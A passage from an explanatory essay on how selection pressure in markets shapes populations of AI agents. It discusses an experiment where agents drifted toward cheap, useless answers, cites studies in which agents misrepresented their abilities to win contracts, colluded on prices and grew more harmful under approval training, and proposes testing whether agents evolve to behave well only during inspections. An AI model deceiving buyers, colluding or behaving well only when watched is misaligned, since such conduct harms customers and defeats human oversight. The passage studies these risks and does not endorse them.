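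The experiment supports part of each side's case. The population became accurate when the selection rule punished mistakes, as Boudry and Friederich would expect of good breeding. When the rule ignored mistakes, the agents came to use few tokens and give useless answers, without any of them having to intend this. The token market is an extreme case, though, because real customers usually stop paying for answers that are wrong nine times out of ten. The result applies best to work that customers can't easily check. Pilgrim and colleagues didn't test a market that penalised both mistakes and token use.

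The inherited material was plain English, so the researchers could read what had evolved and trace each prompt back to its founder. This lends some support to the idea that archives help oversight, at least for short prompts. Doing the same with thousands of lines of code, or with weights, would be much harder.

Pilgrim and colleagues summarise three other studies that looked more directly at deception and collusion. In Ying and colleagues (2026), agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions, and they came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. Tian (2026) found that two agents could learn to coordinate prices when another language model wrote their strategic guidance. El and Zou (2025) trained agents to win an audience's approval and found that harmful behaviour increased. The bidding study shows that competition can encourage deception, but not that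 natural selection would spread it, because each agent improved itself and there was no population in which some prompts were copied more than others.

Small simulations can show that a few simple conditions are enough for a harmful trait to spread, but not how likely this is in the real economy, where generations are longer, buyers differ and people can change the rules. The market experiment used one model and one kind of task, and the researchers adjusted some of its settings in a pilot. Its agents didn't trade or communicate, and they couldn't copy themselves.

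Researchers could test the dispute more directly by adding inspections to such a market and varying how often they catch a corner-cutter. With the numbers used earlier, corner-cutting should spread if inspections catch fewer than one in six corner-cutters and shrink if they catch more. They could then add signs that an inspection is under way and see whether agents that behave well only during inspections evolve before the other corner-cutters disappear.
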